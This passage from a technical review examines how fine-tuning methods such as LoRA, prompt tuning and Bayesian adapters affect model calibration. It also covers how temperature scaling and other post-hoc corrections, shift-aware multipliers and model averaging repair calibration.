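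LoRA's predicted probabilities clustered more below 0.1 and above 0.9, which Ding and colleagues interpreted as some overconfidence. Extreme probabilities are only a problem if they are wrong too often, and the similar ECEs suggest that most were not. Ding and colleagues also raised LoRA's rank where necessary so that it matched full fine-tuning on both training and test data. If fitting the training labels triggers logit growth, we should expect two methods that fit them equally well to have similar calibration.

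Many comparisons match the methods less carefully. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate can leave it undertrained. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, choosing a separate rate for each method raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6. LoRA then scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1% over 15 runs each, and LoRA's results varied much less between runs than before. The study measured only accuracy, but an undertrained model usually also has smaller logits, so a poorly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look less overconfident than it would be at a suitable rate.

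The learning rate also affects the comparison in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, in which RoBERTa had a much lower ECE after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. All runs used the same low rate, and LoRA at rank 4 was right on only 54% of held-out examples, against 67% for full fine-tuning. A more serious problem is that the ECEs almost certainly describe training examples, so they are not evidence that full fine-tuning gives better calibration on new data. The fully fine-tuned model had an average confidence of 0.96 and a reported ECE of 0.018, which together require an accuracy of at least about 94%, far above its 67% on held-out examples.

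Other direct comparisons are also mixed. He and colleagues found that LoRA lowered ECE on four of six test sets, but in the FINCH experiments it harmed stated confidence slightly more than standard fine-tuning. In the audio experiment by Zhang and colleagues, LoRA left the model less underconfident than full fine-tuning. The tabular results for LoRA duplicate those for full fine-tuning, so they can't be used to compare the two methods.

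### Training even fewer parameters

LoRA-XS is a stricter test of the hypothesis. It freezes two thin matrices from a decomposition of the pretrained weights and trains only a small square matrix between them (Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025, *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*). At rank 2, it trains only four numbers per weight matrix.

In one test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), ordinary LoRA at rank 2 had an accuracy of 86.5% and an ECE of 0.116. LoRA-XS had 85.9% and 0.096 at rank 16, with 256 trainable parameters per matrix, and 82.2% and 0.065 at rank 2. ECE fell with the number of trainable parameters, as the hypothesis predicts, but accuracy also fell, by more than four points at the smallest size. LoRA's ECE varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the difference between the first two results may be due to chance.

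Trojan and Gebala constrained LoRA in another way, by training one small network to generate the LoRA matrices for all layers. They also tried fixing every $A$ matrix at random values, so that the network generated only the $B$ matrices. They conclude that this restriction improves ECE but somewhat lowers accuracy. That held when the generating network was a transformer. When it was a simpler feed-forward network, fixing $A$ raised ECE from 0.116 to 0.130 on CoLA and from 0.037 to 0.047 on SST-2, and it also lowered accuracy.

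The number of parameters doesn't determine calibration across different kinds of adapters either. In *PVeRA*, Fillioux, Ferrante and colleagues (2025) adapted the image model DINOv2 to the 19 tasks of VTAB-1k, splitting each task's 1,000 labelled images into 800 for training and 200 for validation. They measured adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE with equally many predictions in each bin. Averaged over the tasks, LoRA, VeRA and their own method, PVeRA, were better calibrated than the other adapters they tested.

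PVeRA trains 30,720 parameters in DINOv2, and LoRA at rank 8 would train almost ten times as many. Like PVeRA, (IA)³ trains very few parameters, but it was worse calibrated than LoRA, so the way an adapter changes the network seems to matter more than its size. Fillioux and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether any adapter would have been better calibrated than a fully fine-tuned DINOv2.

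### Prompt-tuned CLIP

Prompt tuning changes very little of CLIP, which makes it the hardest test of the hypothesis. Zero-shot CLIP's logit for a class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the class's text vector. CoOp, the basic prompt-tuning method, replaces the words before the class name with learned vectors and keeps both encoders frozen. Four vectors of 512 numbers would be 2,048 trainable parameters. Because all classes share these vectors, a tuned model can also recognise new classes (those not in the tuning data) from their names alone.

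Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tested seven such methods on eleven datasets. They tuned CLIP on a few images from some of the classes and tested it on both tuned and new classes. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on the tuned classes and overconfident on the new ones, the reverse of what one might expect.

*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* gives part of the explanation. The cross-entropy loss pushes each image away from the texts of the wrong classes. The image vectors are frozen, so the text vectors spread apart instead. The learned input vectors are the same for every class, so the texts of new classes spread apart too. Small movements matter because CLIP multiplies similarities by 100. If an image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 with two classes, the logits differ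 by 1 and the confidence is 0.73. If the similarities become 0.26 and 0.23, the confidence is 0.95.

On tuned classes, accuracy rises along with confidence, so CoOp stayed well calibrated on the tuned half of a dataset of car photographs. On new classes, accuracy hardly changes, so the extra confidence makes the model overconfident. KgCoOp, a variant that penalises text vectors for moving away from their original positions, kept CLIP's original level of confidence. That level suited the new classes but was too low for the tuned classes, where tuning had made the model more accurate. Staying close to the pretrained model preserves its confidence, which preserves calibration only where accuracy has not changed.

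Two papers from 2026 also find underconfidence on tuned classes for CoOp, and attribute it to text vectors moving closer together. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a shrinking logit margin, the gap between the top two classes. It finds that margins grow too large on new classes.

Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, back the same account with a bound. If $\theta$ is the angle between the text vectors of the two most probable classes, then

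$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} \le 2 \times 100 \times \sin(\theta/2).$$

As the two vectors move together, $\theta$ shrinks and so does the highest possible confidence. In practice the bound is very loose. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, it allows a log ratio of about 45 between the top two probabilities, which is near certainty. It would limit the top class to nine times the probability of the second only if the similarity were above 0.9997. Ahamed and colleagues also report only a weak correlation across datasets between these angles and ECE on tuned classes. The evidence that spreading text vectors cause overconfidence on new classes is therefore better than the evidence that collapsing vectors cause underconfidence on tuned ones.

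### Logit range and the proposed fixes

Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, studied adapted CLIP models on shifted images. They found that calibration got worse after adaptation even though the logit norm (the length of the vector of logits) fell, while the logit range (the difference between the largest and smallest logit) increased. Earlier research on other networks had blamed overconfidence on the norm, but the norm is a poor guide because adding the same number to every logit can change it without changing any probability.

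Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives an image logits of 24, 22 and 20, and the adapted model gives 23, 18 and 15. The norm drops from 38.2 to 32.8, but the range between the largest and smallest logits doubles from 4 to 8, and confidence rises from 0.867 to 0.993. Murugesan and colleagues rescale each image's logits to the range that zero-shot CLIP gives the same image. This changes the adapted logits to 24, 21.5 and 20 and lowers confidence to 0.909. The rescaling can happen during or after training, and it lowered calibration error under shift while keeping accuracy. On tuned classes, the zero-shot range may be too small, for the same reason that KgCoOp is underconfident.

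Other fixes try to treat tuned and new classes differently. The simplest correction, temperature scaling fitted on tuned classes, can worsen calibration on new ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, CLIP tuned on ImageNet with ProDA had an ECE of 0.048 on tuned classes and 0.016 on new ones. Temperature scaling raised the model's confidence, which reduced ECE to 0.019 on tuned classes but increased it to 0.039 on new ones.

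Wang and colleagues instead lower the confidence for a new class if tuning has moved its text vector further from those of the tuned classes. They define a class's closeness as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the average distance to its nearest tuned classes, and multiply the logits by its closeness after tuning divided by its closeness before. If $d$ grows from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio is $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. For CoOp, this cut ECE on new classes by an average of 6.8 percentage points over the eleven datasets.

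*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* proposes penalising changes to the text vectors of nouns that are related to the tuned classes but not among them. The nouns are drawn from the dictionary database WordNet at each tuning step. The penalty keeps the spread of unfamiliar classes' text vectors close to its original level without restraining those of the tuned classes. It lowered CoOp's ECE by 8.1 points on average.

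Sharifdeen and colleagues combine two penalties. One favours margins that are large on average and similar across images:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha \cdot \text{mean}(m) + \beta \cdot \text{variance}(m).$$

Ahamed and colleagues add two penalties to prompt tuning. The first pushes the text vectors of different classes apart. Used alone, it can raise expected calibration error (ECE) on new classes, because larger margins also make wrong answers more confident. The second penalty therefore keeps the average and spread of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. Together, the penalties reduced calibration error on new classes across nine prompt-tuning methods and 15 datasets.

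These studies show that training very few parameters does not protect calibration. They do not include a CLIP model fully fine-tuned under the same conditions, so they do not show whether full fine-tuning on the same few images would do more harm.

### Averaging over plausible weights

A small dataset rarely determines a model's weights. Many different settings of the LoRA matrices may fit a few hundred labels equally well and still disagree about a new case. Ordinary training picks one setting and uses its probabilities as they are. A Bayesian method keeps a distribution over settings and averages their predictions:

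$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s),$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ are weights drawn from that distribution. Suppose three settings give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30. The average is 0.75, although ordinary training might have picked the setting that gives 0.99. On an easy case where all three give 0.99, the average remains 0.99. Temperature scaling treats both cases alike, so it cannot make this distinction.

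The methods differ in how they find the distribution. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained LoRA model and measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Where the loss is nearly flat, the data have not determined the weights, so the method lets them vary more. Variational methods such as BLoB learn an average and a spread for the weights during training. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates both LoRA matrices from small random matrices, nine by nine in its main experiments, and learns the distribution of the small matrices. This adds 0.42 million parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million.

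Lin and colleagues compared these approaches for Llama-2-7B on six question-answering datasets. They also trained models on one of these, OpenBookQA, and tested them on computer science, engineering, law and health questions. The table shows their average results, with times as multiples of plain LoRA's.

| Method | Accuracy, six tasks | ECE, WinoGrande-S | ECE, six tasks | ECE, four distant subjects | Training time | Answering time |
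|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 75.9% | 0.308 | 0.180 | 0.355 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.182 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Laplace | 76.1% | 0.078 | 0.048 | 0.172 | 1.12 | 4.36 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 0.094 | 0.051 | 0.192 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 1.23 | 2.79 |

Plain LoRA was severely overconfident. On WinoGrande-S, a small fill-in-the-blank dataset with two choices per sentence, it was wrong 32% of the time and had an ECE of 0.308, so it was almost certain of nearly every answer. All the alternatives removed most of the calibration error. Temperature scaling alone cut the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.064, and the three Bayesian methods, which differed too little to rank, reached about 0.05.

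Lin and colleagues highlight their method's best result, an 84% reduction in ECE on WinoGrande-S. But its NLL on that task was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from always giving each word a 50% probability. The method therefore made some very confident mistakes despite its low ECE. BLoB had an NLL of 0.63 on the same task.

Label smoothing may account for part of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage. Lin and colleagues used it with a rate of 0.1, and Huang and colleagues found that it lowers ECE by itself. The plain LoRA model was probably trained without it, since smoothing at that rate discourages the near-certain predictions that model made on WinoGrande-S. The comparison also seems to combine results from different runs, because the temperature-scaled model's accuracy on WinoGrande-S is a point lower than plain LoRA's, and temperature scaling cannot change a model's answers.

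Averaging helped more on questions unlike the training data, although none of the methods was well calibrated there. On the four distant subjects, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest average ECE, at 0.152, and was right on 38% to 51% of the questions. Temperature scaling also helped little with long worked solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it reduced the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 0.122 to 0.107, compared with 0.058 for Bayesian-LoRA.

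Most of the extra computation comes when the model answers, because each sampled set of weights requires its own pass through the network. Bayesian-LoRA took 2.8 times as long as plain LoRA with four samples and 1.5 times as long with two. Merging the average weights into the model avoids the extra passes, but gives one prediction instead of an average over several.

Some Bayesian methods also need much more storage. Marszałek and colleagues compared methods based on SWAG, which estimates a distribution over weights from those a model passes through late in training. For RoBERTa-large at rank 8, plain LoRA has 0.8 million parameters, and adding SWAG raises this to between 5.5 and 9.4 million. LoRA-XS with SWAG needs only 74,000 parameters. With 15 samples per prediction, it had about half the ECE of plain LoRA, averaged over several GLUE tasks.

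Bayesian averaging should help most when labels are scarce, because the data then leave more of the weights undetermined. Marszałek and colleagues tested this by reducing the training data to as little as 10% of the original. They found that all the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, and concluded that the Bayesian versions were no more robust to the loss of labels than the others.

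## Can calibration be repaired after fine-tuning?

Calibration can often be repaired after fine-tuning by dividing all of the model's logits by a single number. This removes most of the calibration error on data like the fine-tuning data, and a few hundred held-out labels, sometimes fewer, are probably enough to find the number. The correction can fail badly when the data change, and it cannot help the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

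### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and dividing by one below 1 raises it. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94 at temperature 1 and 0.74 at temperature 2. Because the temperature is positive, the division keeps the logits in the same order, so the model chooses the same class at every temperature.

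The usual way to find $T$ is to minimise NLL on $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(T).$$

The temperature must be fitted on held-out examples because the model may already classify every training example correctly, in which case lowering the temperature always reduces the training loss.

In the two-class example, the model made 90 predictions at a confidence of 0.98, of which 80 were right, and 10 at 0.70, of which 6 were right. A temperature of about 1.87 minimizes the NLL of these predictions, lowering 0.98 to 0.89 and 0.70 to 0.61. ECE falls from 0.092 to about 0.001. Calibration would be worse on fresh data, because here the temperature is fitted and tested on the same predictions.

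$T$ is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global one. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same number to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling a standard repair for neural networks in 2017.

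### Corrections with more parameters

Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, an older method for two-class tasks. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$. Vector scaling extends this to many classes, with a separate multiplier and shift for each class. Matrix scaling lets each class's new logit depend on all the old ones.

Two other methods don't assume a formula for the correction. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the outcome frequency observed in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and the data determine the number of steps. With more than two classes, both methods usually fit a separate correction for each class.

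| Method | Numbers to fit, $K$ classes | ECE, birds (200 classes) | ECE, cars (196 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.092 | 0.043 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 0.211 | 0.105 |
| Histogram binning | bins × $K$ | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Isotonic regression | varies | 0.052 | 0.043 |

Matrix scaling made calibration much worse for both of the networks that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned. On the bird dataset, it had to fit 40,200 parameters from 2,897 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it had to fit only 110 parameters from 5,000 images, and it reduced one network's ECE from 0.046 to 0.010. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which suggests that most of the error came from the overall size of the logits.

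Histogram binning beat temperature scaling on the cars, but ECE also uses bins and so favors methods that do the same. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, avoids this problem by ranking methods on the Brier score. It tested dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, covering tables and images. Binning methods did well on ECE, but on tabular data they often made the Brier score worse. Smooth formulas close to Platt scaling did best on two-class tasks. With more classes, the best method was a version of matrix scaling whose penalties depend on the numbers of examples and classes, so having many parameters is harmful mainly when they aren't penalized.

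The benefit also depended on the kind of model. For older tabular models such as boosted trees, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected probabilities. Correction nearly always helped image classifiers. Eight of the 13 two-class image tasks involve breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, apparently using the networks that Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned. Platt scaling was best on this group and beat more than 80% of the other methods, while the uncorrected models beat fewer than 20%.

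### How many labels does a correction need?

Held-out labels are labels the model cannot train on. Zhang and colleagues held out a fifth of theirs, which would be only 20 labels for a project with 100.

A small held-out set gives an imprecise temperature. For a model that has the same confidence on every case and is right 90% of the time, temperature scaling sets the confidence to the model's accuracy on the held-out examples. That differs from the true accuracy by about 0.03 on average with 50 labels, 0.02 with 200 and less than 0.01 with 1,000. Fifty labels are therefore worth using on a model with an ECE of 0.20 but not on one with an ECE of 0.03, because the error they introduce is about as large as the one they would correct.

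Very small held-out sets carry a worse risk. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model gets every held-out example right, the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the rescaled model becomes certain of every answer. A model with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 36%. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this, but it would also have kept the underconfident audio model from being repaired. A mild penalty on extreme temperatures is probably better when underconfidence is possible.

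Cross-validated fitting uses every label for both fine-tuning and fitting the correction. It divides the labels into, say, five parts and fine-tunes five models, each on four of the parts. Every example then has a prediction from a model that did not train on it, and the correction can be fitted to all of these predictions. Scikit-learn now offers temperature scaling inside its cross-validation tool. The user can keep all five models and average their corrected predictions, or fine-tune a final model on all the labels and give it the temperature from the other five. The single final model takes less compute to run, but it is riskier for full fine-tuning because the size of the logits depends on when training stops, and a run on more data may stop at a different point. No study seems to have tested this directly on fully fine-tuned networks.

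The most encouraging evidence about small calibration sets comes from models without any fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied temperature scaling to 35 zero-shot image-text models such as CLIP. Average ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no image in the set. Histogram binning needed about 100 images, and vector scaling about 5,000, because it needs examples of every class. The results are averages over ten random draws, so they don't show how bad an unlucky draw can be.

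For familiar data, this should largely carry over to full fine-tuning. Estimating one number works the same way however the model was trained, and about 100 held-out recordings were enough to repair the fully fine-tuned audio model's calibration. An imprecise temperature also harms some models less than others. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), which trains CLIP on data spread over many devices, LoRA-tuned models kept a low ECE over a wide range of temperatures, while zero-shot CLIP's calibration worsened quickly above its best temperature.

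After fine-tuning, a temperature fitted on one dataset probably no longer works as well on others. Tu and colleagues could calibrate zero-shot image-text models for drawings of ImageNet classes using ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Artificial images also worked, cutting average ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07. In tests that included drawings and sketches, conventional ImageNet classifiers, some of them first pretrained on a larger dataset, had an average ECE of 0.15 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.05 for the image-text models.

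### Where one temperature fails

The fitted temperature reflects the model's accuracy on the held-out data and does not change when accuracy falls. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) used a single temperature to match each model's average confidence to its accuracy on familiar data. Their standard models, several of them full fine-tunes, then had an average ECE of 0.016 on familiar data and 0.113 on shifted data. Adding texture photographs to the held-out set, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, partly corrects this problem.

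A single temperature also fails when a model is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. For example, a model might sort scans into "healthy" and "ill", giving each answer equally often. Both answers are right 85% of the time, but the model's confidence is 0.95 when it answers "healthy" and 0.75 when it answers "ill", so its ECE is 0.10. The best temperature, about 1.3, lowers the confidences to 0.91 and 0.70 and leaves ECE at 0.10. Platt scaling repairs this model completely, with a multiplier of 0.86 and a shift of 0.79 towards "ill", because the shift lets the two confidences move in opposite directions. In a task with hundreds of classes, the equivalent repair needs many labels for each class.

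Calibration is hardest to repair on unrelated inputs, such as the Wikipedia passages that He and colleagues gave to RoBERTa, because a temperature that lowers confidence on them also lowers it on familiar inputs.

### Using the gap to the original model

A correction can respond to individual inputs if it has a signal for how far to trust the model on each one. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* takes that signal from the original model. For each image, the method measures the average gap between the fine-tuned model's logits $P_i$ and the original's $\hat P_i$ over the $N$ classes, and turns it into a multiplier for the fine-tuned logits:

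$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|P_i - \hat P_i|, \qquad \gamma = \alpha\, e^{-kz}.$$

Here the logits are CLIP's similarities before the usual multiplication by 100, $\alpha$ is 1.10 and $k$ is 15. The multiplier is 1 at a gap of about 0.006, so smaller gaps raise confidence slightly and larger gaps lower it. At a gap of 0.03 the multiplier is 0.70, which would lower a two-class confidence of 0.95 to 0.89. An optional step squares multipliers below 0.9 or above 1, which would lower the confidence in this example to 0.81 instead.

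The method needs no labels once $\alpha$ and $k$ are set, and the tests used the same values for all 11 datasets. For classes absent from the tuning data, the squaring step lowered average ECE over five prompt-tuning methods from 0.053 to 0.042. Without that step, the average was 0.049, and ECE rose for PromptSRC. For the tuned classes, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower average ECE (0.030 against 0.033), but it needs labels. Isotonic regression raised ECE for four of the five methods, from an average of 0.044 without correction to 0.070.

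The paper supports the signal by showing that $z$ and ECE have positive mutual information during training. This is weak support, because mutual information is never negative and both quantities change as training goes on. The gap is also a flawed measure. If fine-tuning raised every similarity by 0.02, no probability would change, but $z$ would be 0.02 and the method would shrink the logits by almost a fifth.

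These results are all for lightly tuned models. Full fine-tuning probably moves the logits much further, so the default $k$ could make a fully fine-tuned CLIP badly underconfident. The method also works only if the original model already gives probabilities for the task, which rules out most image encoders and text classifiers.

### Training the correction into the model

Another option is to continue training until the model needs no correction for each new dataset. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried this with language models that had become overconfident through preference alignment. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and shift, together called $\alpha$, and solves one optimisation problem inside another:

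$$\max_{\alpha}\; H\bigl(\alpha, \theta(\alpha)\bigr) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta; \alpha).$$

The inner problem trains the model parameters $\theta$ on labelled examples with the usual cross-entropy loss. The outer problem adjusts $\alpha$ to increase $H$, the average entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which requires no labels. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally probable, so increasing it discourages overconfidence. Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would take far too much computation, so CALM takes a few training steps, uses the drop in loss to estimate how far the model is from the inner optimum, and includes that estimate in the update.

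The table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions. The training data were general instructions in the shifted test and questions from the same benchmark in the matched test.

| Model | No correction, shifted | One temperature, shifted | CALM, shifted | One temperature, matched | CALM, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
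| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With matched data, scaling by a single temperature calibrated all four models better than CALM did and took very little computation. Under distribution shift, the single temperature made calibration worse for two models, and CALM did better on three. Part of CALM's gain came with a loss of accuracy, which fell from 59.8% to 51.6% for Mistral. The results for Mistral and Llama also varied noticeably between runs.

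The objective does not specify the point where confidence equals accuracy, so entropy can keep rising past it. Jin and colleagues searched for the training settings with the lowest ECE that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy, so the method still depended partly on labels. They also trained only LoRA matrices on a compressed model. It is an open question whether the method could repair a model that full fine-tuning had made overconfident.

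### Why a correction cannot improve refinement

Temperature scaling and other methods that act only on a model's probabilities cannot separate two cases that start with identical probabilities, even if one is easy and the other hard. Berta and colleagues cite the general result that such a correction can never reduce refinement error. It leaves refinement error unchanged if different predictions stay different, and can increase it if it merges them, as binning does. The Brier score is therefore a fair way to rank these corrections, since any improvement in it must come from calibration.

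In the two-class example, temperature scaling lowers the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.113. No correction that uses only the model's two confidence levels can lower it further, because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones at the same level. Temperature scaling moves both the right and wrong answers at 0.98 to 0.89. This is the reason for the advice to pick the training epoch with the best refinement and fit the temperature afterwards.

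With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how well the model's confidence in its chosen answer ranks cases. For example, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 in one case and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 in another is more confident about the first. At a temperature of 0.5, the confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, and the order reverses.

Shift-Aware Calibration avoids this limit because its multiplier also depends on the original model's logits, so two cases with the same fine-tuned probabilities can get different confidences. This can improve or harm refinement, depending on whether the gap between the models is a reliable sign of a harder case.

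### Averaging with the original model

The original model can also contribute to the answer itself. WiSE-FT, which *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced, averages the parameters of the two models:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

The result is one model that takes the normal amount of compute to run. The paper recommends $\alpha = 0.5$, which gave an average accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted versions within 0.4 points of that of the best fixed value. There is little evidence on calibration, and it is discouraging. In the FINCH experiments on language models, WiSE-FT harmed stated confidence slightly more than standard fine-tuning did on one task and about as much on the other two.

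Averaging predictions requires running two models on each input, but they don't need to have the same architecture. Kumar, Ma and colleagues combined a standard model with a "robust" one that did better on shifted data, such as zero-shot CLIP or a linear probe. They calibrated each model with its own temperature, fitted on familiar data, and then averaged the probabilities. Across 11 natural shifts, the ensembles averaged 74.5% accuracy on shifted data, against 65.2% for the standard models and 72.3% for the robust ones. On familiar data they averaged 90.3%, also higher than either type of model alone.

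Temperature scaling matters when averaging the two models' probabilities because an overconfident model has too much influence on the result. Suppose there are two classes, and the fine-tuned model gives "cat" 0.99 while the original gives it 0.10. The average is 0.545, so the answer is "cat". If temperature scaling first lowers 0.99 to 0.85, the average is 0.475 and the answer changes. Across 14 datasets, including three with deliberately misleading cues, calibrating the models before averaging raised accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%.

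Higher accuracy does not guarantee that the averaged probabilities are calibrated. Suppose two calibrated models use independent evidence in a two-class task with equally common classes, and both give the same answer a probability of 0.8. Each model's odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, and the true probability is about 0.94. The average is still 0.8. Averaging should therefore make predictions somewhat underconfident on familiar data. Under shift, both models tend to be overconfident, so the same effect may help. This fits the finding by Roschewitz and colleagues that correcting each model before averaging worked best under shift.

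Many pretrained models cannot perform the new task before fine-tuning, but a linear probe on the frozen network can take the original model's place. Kumar and colleagues averaged such a probe with a fully fine-tuned network on four image datasets. On Entity-30, where the shifted test set contains new kinds of object from the same 30 broad categories, the fine-tuned network was 60.7% accurate, the probe 63.2% and the average of the two 64.7%. The average also matched the fine-tuned network on familiar images, at 93.7% against 93.6%.
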